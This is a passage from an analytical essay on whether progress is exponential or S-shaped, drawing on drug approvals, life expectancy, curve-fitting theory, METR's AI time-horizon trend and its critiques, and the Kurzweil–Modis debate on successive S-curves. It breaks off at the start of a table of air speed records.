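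The pessimists' better reply is about money. Real research spending cannot grow by 7.7% a year forever in a world economy that grows by about 3%. If spending growth had to slow to 3% while productivity kept falling as before, approvals would fall by 4.7% a year. Affordability would then limit all future approvals to about 21 years' worth at the current rate. Soft Machines extrapolates to 2329, when a single new drug would cost more than the whole world's output, and rightly calls this ludicrous. The calculation assumes that an exponential decline that ended around 2010 will continue for three centuries, and people who warn against extrapolating exponential growth should be just as wary of this.

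But effort may already be levelling off. The data company Citeline has tracked the number of drugs in development since the 1980s. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* reports that this number rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, then fell to 22,940 at the start of 2026. Part of the drop comes from a change in how Citeline collects its data, and the company thinks the true number has probably been flat for a few years. If so, the industry can no longer rely on a growing number of candidates to make up for a low success rate.

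### The long rise in life expectancy

Lifespans are a broader test, since they reflect surgery, vaccines and public health as well as drugs. The classic study, *Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002), plots the highest national life expectancy for women in each year since about 1840. New Zealand held the record until 1950, then Norway until the 1980s, then Japan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says*. The record rose by three months a year for 160 years, or 40 years in all. For men the rise was slightly slower but just as steady.

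Oeppen and Vaupel used the record holder because life expectancy in a single country can level off when its health system is mismanaged, and they argued that most apparent ceilings were of this kind. Experts had been announcing ceilings for decades. In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin put the highest achievable life expectancy just below 65, although life expectancy for women in New Zealand was already higher. Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy* finds that actual life expectancy passed such predicted limits within five years on average.

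A straight line is also evidence against the exponential view. Between 1950 and 2010, real spending on drug research rose about a hundredfold and the tools of biology improved enormously, yet record life expectancy kept rising at roughly its old pace of three months a year. If better tools made health improve exponentially, that pace should have increased over this period.

Other demographers doubted that the line was so straight. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, a reply from the French demographic institute INED, argues that life expectancy rose faster while doctors and public-health officials were defeating infectious disease, and more slowly once most progress came from treating and preventing heart disease. *Are Global and Regional Improvements in Life Expectancy* credits the demographers Jacques Vallin and France Meslé with dividing the line into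 these segments.

### Has the rise slowed?

The strongest statement of the pessimists' case is a 2024 paper in *Nature Aging* by Jay Olshansky and three colleagues, who examined the countries with the highest life expectancy between 1990 and 2019. According to *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026), they found that gains had declined considerably over those three decades and judged radical life extension implausible in this century. They estimated that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100 unless medicine can slow ageing itself. *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024) adds that average life expectancy rose over the period but maximum lifespan did not, which fits an S-curve.

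Olshansky's explanation, in TIME, is that clean water, vaccines and modern treatments are close to doing all they can.

All these figures are for "period" life expectancy, which is how long a baby would live if this year's death rates never changed. A bad year can lower it without shortening many lives. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) avoided this problem by grouping people in 23 rich countries by birth year. Most of those born after 1938 are still alive, so the study used six methods to forecast when they will die.

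From the 1900 birth cohort to the 1938 one, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years per cohort. This pace is not comparable with Oeppen and Vaupel's three months a year, because people born in 1920 also benefited from every treatment that arrived during their lives. If that pace had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. For the cohorts from 1939 to 2000, the six methods predict gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per cohort, a slowdown of 37% to 52%, and they predict that none of these cohorts will live to 100 on average.

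Forecasts like these have been too pessimistic before. Andrade and colleagues tested five of the methods on people born from 1919 to 1938, whose lifespans they already knew. For the leading country, each method's error was between 13% and 79% as large as the shortfall that the same method now predicts for people born just afterwards. An error at the top of that range would account for most of the predicted shortfall.

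The breakdown by age is better evidence, because it shows that most of the slowdown has already happened. In Switzerland, often the leading country in these forecasts, the average gain drops from 0.52 years per cohort to 0.20. More than half of that drop comes from deaths before age five, and 70% from deaths before 20. The study did not need to forecast those deaths, since even its youngest cohort had reached 20. Doubling the predicted improvement in death rates at every age raises the Swiss gain only to 0.32 years.

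Preventing infant deaths can raise life expectancy only so far. If a country halves its infant mortality from 100 deaths per 1,000 babies to 50, and each of the 50 additional survivors lives 80 years, average life expectancy rises by four years. Halving it from four deaths per 1,000 to two adds about two months. Doctors prevent the same share of infant deaths in both cases, but in the second there are far fewer deaths to prevent.

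That ceiling applies to one problem, which medicine has largely solved, and does not show that medicine is running out of ways to help older people. People over 60 contributed 0.11 years per cohort to the Swiss gain in the earlier period and 0.09 in the later one, a much smaller decline, though the later figure rests mostly on forecasts.

### Leaders and laggards

Bonnet and colleagues studied 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. In the 1990s, life expectancy rose by an average of about 100 days a year for men and 72 for women. By 2018–19, the annual gains had fallen to 55 days for men and 35 for women. Gains slowed the most in regions where life expectancy was already behind.

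| Gain in life expectancy, days per year | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, highest tenth of regions | 90 | 97 | 77 |
| Men, lowest tenth of regions | 129 | 106 | 59 |
| Women, highest tenth of regions | 60 | 66 | 44 |
| Women, lowest tenth of regions | 94 | 75 | 39 |

A lack of discoveries can hardly explain the slowdown in the regions with the lowest life expectancy, because people elsewhere in Europe, often in the same country, live years longer with existing medical knowledge. Bonnet and colleagues link the slowdown closely to death rates between the ages of 55 and 74. These rose across large areas, particularly in Germany and France, and a lack of new discoveries would not make them rise.

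They are more optimistic about the leading regions, where they call the gains remarkably stable. That is reasonable for men, since the yearly gain in the region with the highest male life expectancy even rose, from 64 days in the 1990s to 96 in the 2010s. But it is generous for women, whose gains in the highest tenth of regions fell by more than a quarter. Record female life expectancy in these regions rose by only 48 days a year in the 2010s. Oeppen and Vaupel, who also tracked the record for women, found that it historically rose by three months, or about 91 days, a year. By that measure, women's progress in Western Europe ran at about half its historical pace in the 2010s.

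### Observations that would separate the explanations

If the number of drugs in development stays at its current plateau, it would help test whether discoveries are running out. If they are, a constant number of candidates should produce fewer and fewer approvals, but if productivity really has been flat since 2010, approvals should stay near their present level. Drugs take years to go through trials, so the answer will not be clear before the 2030s.

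Comparing diseases would help show whether drug development costs have risen because ideas are scarce or because new drugs must compete with generics. If generics are to blame, costs should have risen most where good cheap drugs exist, and companies should do better where there are none. Rare genetic diseases fit that prediction. Alzheimer's and advanced cancers do not, since existing drugs leave plenty of room for improvement and most candidates still fail. Those failures are due either to poor laboratory models or to the diseases themselves, and researchers will need better models to tell which.

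Antibiotics allow a more direct test. A government could promise a large fixed payment for each new class of antibiotic, regardless of sales. If companies then found new classes at roughly 1960s costs, allowing for stricter trials, that would show that cheap generics had stopped the search. If they spent the money and found little, the pessimists would be right that antibiotic discovery had reached the top of its S-curve.

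For lifespans, the most useful figure to track is the death rate among people over 60 in the regions where people live longest. Too few children die there to affect life expectancy much, and these regions cannot improve by copying places that do better. If that death rate fell steadily, it would mean that the slowdown so far comes mostly from having already prevented most early deaths and from neglecting regions that lag behind. The weaker gains among women in Europe's leading regions are the best evidence so far of a more fundamental slowdown, but they cover only one decade.

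## Whether the data can show where on a curve we are

By 2010, drug approvals had been steady for six decades, which could have been mistaken for the long middle of an S-curve. The yearly number then doubled. Sandberg and colleagues explain that people who fit curves make this kind of mistake so often because the early part of an S-curve shows how fast growth started, but almost nothing about when it will slow or how high it will go.

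### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

Sandberg and colleagues write every S-curve in the form of the logistic equation, with a general damping term H(y) in place of 1 − y/L:

y' = k·H(y)·y

H starts at 1 and falls to 0 as the level y rises to the ceiling L. A forecaster can observe the growth rate, y'/y, which equals k·H(y). While y is low, H is close to 1, so the observed growth rate is a good estimate of k. The ceiling affects the growth rate only through H, which has barely changed at that stage, so early data give little information about L.

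A logistic curve lies below the exponential it started on by a percentage exactly equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling it is 1% below, and at 10% it is 10% below. If measurements are off by 10% in either direction, a forecaster will struggle to tell a ceiling ten times the present level from one a thousand times higher.

Better measurements would solve this if the curve were certain to be logistic. A logistic curve has three unknowns (k, L and the date of the inflection point), so three perfect measurements determine all of it. But nothing guarantees that damping follows the logistic formula. Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which it does not:

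H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

Below half the ceiling, 2 − 2y/L is greater than 1, so H is exactly 1 and growth is exponential. Damping begins at half the ceiling, and the slope starts to fall immediately. This table starts from a level of 1, with k at 10% a year.

| Year | Ceiling of 20 | Ceiling of 200 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
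| 30 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 19 | 55 | 55 |
| 50 | 20 | 138 | 148 |
| 60 | 20 | 188 | 403 |

The three columns are identical for the first 23 years, so no one could tell them apart even with infinitely many perfect measurements from those years. Statisticians call such a curve unidentifiable from early data.

Damping that switches on this sharply is a simplification, but something similar happens whenever early and later growth come from different groups. The first people to buy a new technology are enthusiasts, and their behaviour may not show whether everyone else will want it. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated two epidemics in which a tenth of the population differed from the rest in immunity and incubation period. The case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged widely, because the two simulations had different settings for the groups.

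Once the level passes the inflection point, new data help a lot in estimating the ceiling but little in estimating k. By then, half of the growth on a logistic curve has already happened.

### Why fitted inflection points land near the present

When a forecaster has too little data, the fitted inflection point tends to fall close to the day of the forecast, though one might expect it to be sometimes too early and sometimes too late.

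All ceilings far above the present level produce nearly the same curve so far, so the data give no grounds for choosing among them. A ceiling visibly bends the curve only if it is within a few multiples of the present level. If the last few points happen to be low, the best-fitting curve is one that has started to flatten, which puts the estimated ceiling in that range. Sandberg and colleagues find that early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the present level. On a logistic curve, a ceiling at twice the present level means that the inflection point is today. A year later, the level and the estimated ceiling are both higher, and the inflection point again appears to be at the present.

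The drift appears in their contagion simulation, where they repeatedly refitted a logistic curve to the case numbers as the outbreak progressed. The true inflection point came at about time 20, and until then the fitted inflection point kept moving later as the forecast date did. They suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that damping is strong from the start.

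Oil forecasters have made the same error for decades. Yearly production is the slope of the total amount extracted, so a peak in production is an inflection point in the total. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Since then a steady stream of forecasters has announced that the world peak is close, but production was still growing when Sandberg and colleagues wrote in 2021. These forecasters had plenty of data and were right that the amount of oil is finite. (Some of them used methods other than fitting an S-curve, so the fitting error cannot explain every failure.)

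Forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic could be checked sooner. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 predicted that the pandemic would peak in late October and infect 14.12 million people in total. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times that many cases.

### METR's time-horizon trend

The same problem is now central to a dispute about AI. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They paid skilled people to do software tasks, timed them, and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they estimated how the chance of success falls as the time a task takes people increases. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is 50%.

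A two-hour time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI model works, which is usually much less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

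The horizons of the best models from 2019 to 2025 doubled about every seven months. They lie close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, which means the growth was exponential. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks instead of 170 and got the same doubling time for the whole period, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. So if the growth rate has changed, it has risen, whereas the growth rate of a logistic curve falls from the start.

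METR considered an S-curve and rejected it for two reasons. The first is that growth in time horizons has shown no sign of slowing. This is weak evidence against a ceiling, because growth in the table above also shows no sign of slowing until the curve reaches half its ceiling. The second, better reason is that when the data cover only the left side of an S-curve, small differences in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. This is a reason not to trust any fitted ceiling, but a ceiling may still exist.

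### An S-curve through the same points

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted a single logistic curve to METR's data for 15 leading AI models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

The comparison depends on how error is measured. For each AI model, Ge and colleagues squared the gap in minutes between the curve and the measured horizon. METR lists a horizon of 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 5.4 minutes for the original GPT-4. A curve that predicted zero for GPT-4 would add 29 to the total error, and missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 3% would add almost as much. For equal percentage errors, the newest model counts about a thousand times as much as GPT-4.

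The score of 340 is therefore a poor measure of how well the exponential fits most of the record. It is an average over 15 models, so the squared errors total about 5,100, which a single miss of 71 minutes would produce. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a 20% miss counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve by minimizing the squared error in minutes, then compared the two curves on that measure. The logistic curve also has three adjustable numbers, one more than the exponential.

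This choice makes the fit poor at the early end of the record. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is in June 2025. METR measured time horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released that July, so the curve must be near 100 minutes in June and its ceiling must be about 200. If the curve also passes through the 56 minutes measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, it gives GPT-4 a horizon of about six seconds. That is about fifty times too low, but it hardly affects the squared error.

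Counting in minutes has some merit, because on a logarithmic scale a model from 2019 that could do only a few seconds of human work counts as much as one from last month, and a forecaster may care more about recent models. But METR's horizon estimates are least precise for recent models. Its 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes.

A logistic curve is 50% below the exponential it first followed even at the inflection point, a gap no larger than the uncertainty in that one measurement.

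Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say that data alone cannot rule out either view. They say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. They acknowledge that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, and that the two errors are not strictly comparable because the curves were optimised for different things. Their explanation for a coming plateau rests on a second model, which multiplies one S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning and does not diverge from METR's line until July 2026.

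### Where later models fell

The single curve failed almost immediately. Its ceiling of about 200 minutes is 3.3 hours, and METR has measured longer horizons for three newer AI models:

| AI model | Date METR added it | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
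| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 8 May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

Ge and colleagues did not include Opus 4.5 among their 15 models, although METR already had a result for it on the same set of tasks when they finished their paper. The interval for Opus 4.5 is wide enough to include their ceiling. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon for Opus 4.6 that is harder to reconcile with that ceiling. METR published that horizon 11 days after the date on Ge and colleagues' paper. Astral Codex Ten plots the next model against their curve and ranks the paper first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame".

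METR measured Opus 4.6 on its newer set of tasks, which gives 2025 models horizons 7% to 55% longer than the old set did, so the comparison needs a correction. Raising the ceiling by the full 55% brings it to about 5.2 hours, which is still just below the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6.

An exponential forecast was closer, though also too low. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes on the newer tasks, and Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. Over that time, doubling every 196 days gives a horizon of 7 hours, every 131 days gives 8, and every 89 days gives 9.7. All three are within the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, so this measurement counts against the low ceiling but doesn't settle which doubling time is right.

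In January, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised this in case growth had sped up. By March the forecast looked much too low, and Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours.

AI progress could still have a ceiling. A new logistic curve fitted to data that includes Opus 4.6 would have a higher ceiling and a later inflection point. It would be consistent with all the data so far, but it would have the same weakness as the old curve.

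METR has also had difficulty measuring the newest models. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports this problem with an early version of Mythos Preview, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on its existing tasks are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on its abilities, though the results were consistent with an advance roughly on trend.

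Measurement is still a problem in METR's November update. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on work relevant to AI research and warned that such abilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgment; when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

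In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) takes this kind of gap as a reason to distrust the trend for practical purposes. Naam compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of that size would shift the line down without changing its shape, but Naam says the gap is growing. If so, AI is improving more slowly at real research work than at METR's tasks, and where we are on the curve depends on which of the two we mean.

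### What the October reanalysis found

A time horizon is a statistical estimate, unlike a price or a count of DNA bases, so the estimation method could affect the shape of the curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined this in October with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's method assumes that doubling the time a task takes people always adds the same amount to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated that relationship from the data.

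They found that the relationship between how long a task takes a person and how difficult it is for AI models is close to a straight line when time is on a logarithmic scale, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where the line is nearly flat. A task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI model than one that takes 2 minutes. In that range, a slightly better model can therefore have a much longer horizon. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

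This does not overturn the exponential trend, which Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge. They calculated an ability score for each AI model from its results on all the tasks. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly match the logarithms of METR's published horizons. METR's method seems to smooth over the flat stretch, so its chart may be a better record of ability than of task length.

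A straight line on METR's logarithmic scale is then also a straight line when ability is plotted on an ordinary scale. The same AI models have improved exponentially when measured in hours and linearly by this score. As with DNA sequences and world population, whether progress counts as accelerating depends on the measure.

The relationship between task length and difficulty might change again beyond the roughly 30 hours that METR's data cover. If difficulty barely rose with length over another stretch, horizons could rise quickly with little gain in ability. If difficulty rose steeply, horizons could level off while ability kept rising at the same pace, and someone who fitted an S-curve to them would wrongly conclude that AI was reaching a limit.

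In another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined errors in the human times, accounting for failed human attempts and for tasks whose times METR had only roughly guessed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual horizons were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged, so the trend can be much more reliable than any point on it. However, if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, the error would not be uniform and could distort the growth rate, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test.

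### Forecasts of solar power and the opposite mistake

Energy forecasters have placed the inflection point for solar power too early year after year. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on a comparison by A. E. Hoekstra, reports that the International Energy Agency projected in each edition of its annual World Energy Outlook that yearly installations would level off or fall slightly. Each time, solar power kept growing at the same rate as before. When yearly installations are constant, the slope of total capacity stops rising, so each forecast in effect put the inflection point in the year it was published, much as a logistic fit tends to do.

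Such a mistake can persist for years. Suppose that yearly installations grow by a hypothetical 30% and a forecaster expects them to stay flat. After one year the forecast is 23% too low, which might be explained as an unusually good year. After five years it is 73% too low, but by then the forecaster has published four newer forecasts, each starting from the latest figure, so someone who checks only the most recent one will never see the larger error.

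United Nations projections of birth rates show the same pattern for a declining trend. In countries where the rate was falling steadily, the projections kept showing it about to flatten. It may finally have flattened in South Korea, but it is still falling in Colombia and Chile. Anyone who predicts a bend every year will eventually be right, so one success is little evidence that the next such prediction will be correct.

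Astral Codex Ten chose these cases to show that people predict the bend too early, so the cases do not show how often people predict it too late. People predicted it too late for synthetic DNA, sequencing and American nuclear power, and someone who had learned from solar power never to predict a bend would have been wrong about all three.

Nobody seems to have counted, over a fair sample of technologies, how often forecasters predicted a slowdown too early and how often too late. Without that count, neither the slogan that every exponential becomes a sigmoid nor the list of technologies that slowed later than predicted is much help in predicting when the next slowdown will come.

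### Testing on unseen data

A good fit to past data is weak evidence that a curve is the right one. In 1998 the forecasting researchers Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam generated artificial data from known curves and found that measures of fit could not reliably identify which curve had produced the data. A forecaster can learn more by fixing the curve first and then comparing it with data not used in the fit. Ge and colleagues recommend this test themselves, and their single curve proved too low when compared with one new AI model.

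To test a trend, one has to fit the curve to the earlier years and see how far off it is for the most recent ones. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted their method to four-fifths of the groups of related tasks and predicted results on the rest. It beat METR's approach on all 12 of their measures, which is good evidence that it describes today's AI models better. But their calculation doesn't use release dates, so the test can't show how good next year's models will be.

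Such a test can rule out a low ceiling if the level rises above it, but it can't rule out a high one. In the table at the start, if the ceiling were 200, an exponential would pass every test for 46 years and then fail.

### Knowing what sets the limit

Knowing how the process works can make up for what the data lack. Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy measurements from the early part of a logistic curve and used them to estimate its ceiling, which was 1. They repeated this 500 times. Their average estimate was 0.88 when they also had to estimate k, and 1.04 when they knew k in advance. This is a modest improvement in the average, and any single estimate could be much further off.

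Knowing the ceiling itself helps more. A disease can't infect more people than there are, and in a simple model it stops spreading once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has had it, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects at the start. If R₀ is 3, that share is two-thirds. Early in a new epidemic R₀ is uncertain, and people change their behaviour, but the formula still gives a forecaster a much better idea of the ceiling than the first few weeks of case numbers.

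Even then, the timing is hard to predict. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, an earlier post on the same argument, suggests drawing an exponential up to the known ceiling and then guessing how far the real curve will lag behind it. If k is 10% a year, a logistic curve reaches 90% of the ceiling about 23 years after an exponential that started out alongside it. The lag would be different with another form of damping.

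In parts of biology the limit to growth is clear, as with the gains from preventing infant deaths or the size of the AlphaFold Database. Someone who understood that limit could have predicted the flattening before it appeared in the data. No one has a comparable figure for the number of useful drugs still to be found.

Time horizons have no built-in maximum, unlike a test score, which must flatten as it nears 100%. METR (2026) notes a good argument that they will eventually grow super-exponentially, since an AI that could do everything people can would have an infinite horizon, but it has little data on how that growth would look. The available tasks, however, limit how long a horizon can be measured. METR's January set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. By Cotra's count, Opus 4.6 could already solve 14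 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. If measured horizons stop rising on a set like this, researchers should first check whether it still contains enough tasks that the best AI models fail.

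## How one S-curve follows another

A technology can keep improving after one of its methods reaches its limit. Vacuum tubes stopped improving, but computers kept getting faster because engineers replaced the tubes with transistors. Forecasters therefore can't conclude that overall progress will flatten just because every method does, since new methods may keep replacing old ones.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

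*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) turned this observation into a general theory. Kurzweil accepts that each method, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve, but he argues that another takes over when it nears its limit, so overall progress stays exponential. His main example is Moore's law, which he counts as the fifth paradigm in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace it.

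Kurzweil expects successors to keep coming because engineers use each generation of tools to design the next, and because a technology that is getting cheaper attracts more money. Crawford (2020), in *Is progress slowing down?*, adds that talent also moves to where the growth is, so a young Edison would no longer choose to work on electricity.

Kurzweil compared 49 calculating machines by their speed per $1,000. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by about 2000. Because the growth rate was itself rising, growth was super-exponential, and he expected that to continue.

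Computing per dollar grew more slowly than Kurzweil forecast. He expected that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy 20 million billion calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which cost about $1,600 at the time, does about 0.66 million billion simple, low-precision calculations a second. Per dollar, that is about a fiftieth of his forecast. Starting from the level his formula gives for 2001, computing per dollar doubled about every 16 months, which is still very fast but slower than in the 1990s.

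### What the total depends on

Suppose each new method multiplies capability tenfold before its gains level off, and a new one arrives every ten years. Growth speeds up and slows down within each decade but averages about 26% a year over many decades, since 1.26 to the tenth power is about ten. Small changes to these assumptions give very different totals.

| Time between new methods | Gain from each method | Shape of the total |
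|---|---|---|
| always 10 years | always tenfold | exponential, 26% a year |
| 10 years, then each gap 20% shorter | always tenfold | super-exponential: 26%, 33%, 43% a year and so on, infinite after 50 years |
| 10 years, then each gap 20% longer | always tenfold | growth rate falls: 26%, 21%, 17% a year and so on, with no ceiling |
| always 10 years | tenfold, then each gain the square root of the last (3.2, 1.8, 1.3) | S-curve with a ceiling at 100 times the starting level |

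In the last row, the total flattens even though new methods keep arriving. Kurzweil's theory holds only if each new S-curve arrives on time and is about as large as the one before. Crawford similarly distinguishes the size of individual S-curves from how often new ones appear, and admits to not knowing how to measure either.

All four rows also assume that methods multiply each other's effects. If they only add, steady arrivals give a straight line.

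The essay *Isolated narratives of progress* argues that nobody can predict when a new method will arrive, because it often depends on progress in several other fields. RNA vaccines, for example, took more than a decade of work before the supporting technology was good enough. The essay also cites Crawford's count of major breakthroughs in each industrial revolution, which finds three in the first, five in the second and only computing so far in the third. It interprets this pattern as a pause while separate fields catch up with each other, although at first glance the pattern resembles the third row of the table. It also acknowledges that such counts depend on where one draws the boundaries.

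### Modis's reply

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, replies that a chain of S-curves is usually part of a larger S-curve, which also flattens. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italians built their railways in three waves. Both totals levelled off. These are fair examples, but their limits are easy to see, because the number of stable elements and the size of Italy are fixed. The equivalent limit for computing or medicine is much harder to identify.

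Kurzweil does not deny that the total must flatten eventually. He thinks physical limits will not matter this century, so the two men's disagreement is about when it will flatten.

Kurzweil takes shorter gaps between new methods as a sign of acceleration, while Modis takes them as a sign that a technology is nearing its limit. In Modis's model, the small S-curves are longest in the middle of the large one and become shorter and smaller towards its end. If a computer maker's products change three times as often as they used to, Modis concludes that the underlying technology is about 87% of the way to its ceiling. But the model is symmetrical, so products also change that fast when the technology is only 13% of the way there. The 87% estimate therefore depends on knowing that the longest cycle has already passed.

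Modis assumed this about Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had gone the longest before its successor appeared, a little over five years, so he made it the midpoint and expected the whole line to be finished by the late 2020s. Windows 10 then went six years. He also expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise less than eightfold from its 2012 level. Intel's Poulson processor of that year had 3.1 billion, and Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip for AI, has 80 billion, about 26 times as many. (The H100 is a different kind of processor, but a ceiling on transistors per chip should apply to it as well.)

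Modis's broadest argument uses 28 milestones since the Big Bang, which Kurzweil had also used to argue for acceleration. Modis assumes that a milestone's importance equals the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He also assumes that all milestones are equally important, so the change each brings is inversely proportional to that time. An exponential fitted to these values put the next two milestones in 2009 and 2015, with infinite change by about 2023. A bell-shaped curve, the slope of a logistic curve, put them in 2033 and 2078, with change peaking in the mid-1990s.

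In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis switched to 14 milestones since the taming of fire, with AI as the latest. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) dates that milestone to 2023, ten years earlier than his own forecast and 14 years later than the exponential forecast. Modis now expects the next cluster around 2050 and puts the peak at about 2021. The two fits use different milestones, so they are not strictly comparable, but the estimated peak's move from the mid-1990s to the present looks a lot like the drift that Sandberg and colleagues found in fitted inflection points.

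Modis himself raises the best objection to using milestones to measure progress, and it weakens his own argument as much as Kurzweil's. People remember recent events better than distant ones and can overrate them. Someone once told Modis, for example, that Facebook was as important as the Internet. If recent events always seem more important, the milestones people choose will cluster near the present whether or not progress is accelerating.

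### When S-curves multiply

Ge and colleagues, whose single S-curve for AI proved too low, also proved a theorem about several S-curves multiplied together. They write capability at time x as a product of k logistic curves:

f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)·…·σ(x − kα), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Each curve has a ceiling of 1, and their inflection points are α apart, with α at least 2. The theorem divides the result into three periods:

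- Up to time 0, before any inflection point, f grows like e^(kx).
- From then until the last inflection point, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²).
- After the last inflection point, f stays between a quarter and 1, so there is almost nothing left to gain.

The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts. Each logistic curve starts with a growth rate of 1, which falls to 0 as the curve saturates. The growth rate of a product of k such curves therefore starts at k, falls by 1 each time a curve saturates, and reaches 0 after the last. With four components that each grow at 10% a year until they saturate, the product grows at 40%, then 30%, 20%, 10% and finally 0%.

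On a logarithmic scale, this curve bends downward from the first inflection point, unlike Kurzweil's. It does so because every component is already growing at the start, including methods that nobody has invented yet. To fit their model to real AI data, Ge and colleagues use a slightly different formula. They multiply basic ability by 1 + c·r, where r is an S-curve for reasoning and c is a constant. Reasoning contributes almost nothing while c·r is far below 1, and multiplies the total by 1 + c once r reaches its ceiling. With c = 9, this is the tenfold method of the worked example. If such methods arrive at even intervals, the total grows exponentially until the last one saturates.

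The theorem leaves out the "1 +", so it describes well what happens when a fixed set of methods runs out, but it cannot show what growth looks like while new methods are still arriving. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that a plateau without new breakthroughs is built into their model, and that we need knowledge of the field to judge whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming. They also say the assumption that abilities multiply still needs a good deal of testing.

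Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, add S-curves together instead. They fitted the sum to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems since 1950 and concluded that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024 and would fade around 2035 to 2040 unless a fundamental innovation arrived. Their data ended in 2023, so this is another estimate that puts the inflection point close to the time of the analysis. The number of well-known systems could also level off even if each new system were far more capable than the last.

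### Air speed records

The official speed record for crewed aircraft is a case where succession worked for decades and then stopped.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed, km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Deperdussin | propeller | 204 |
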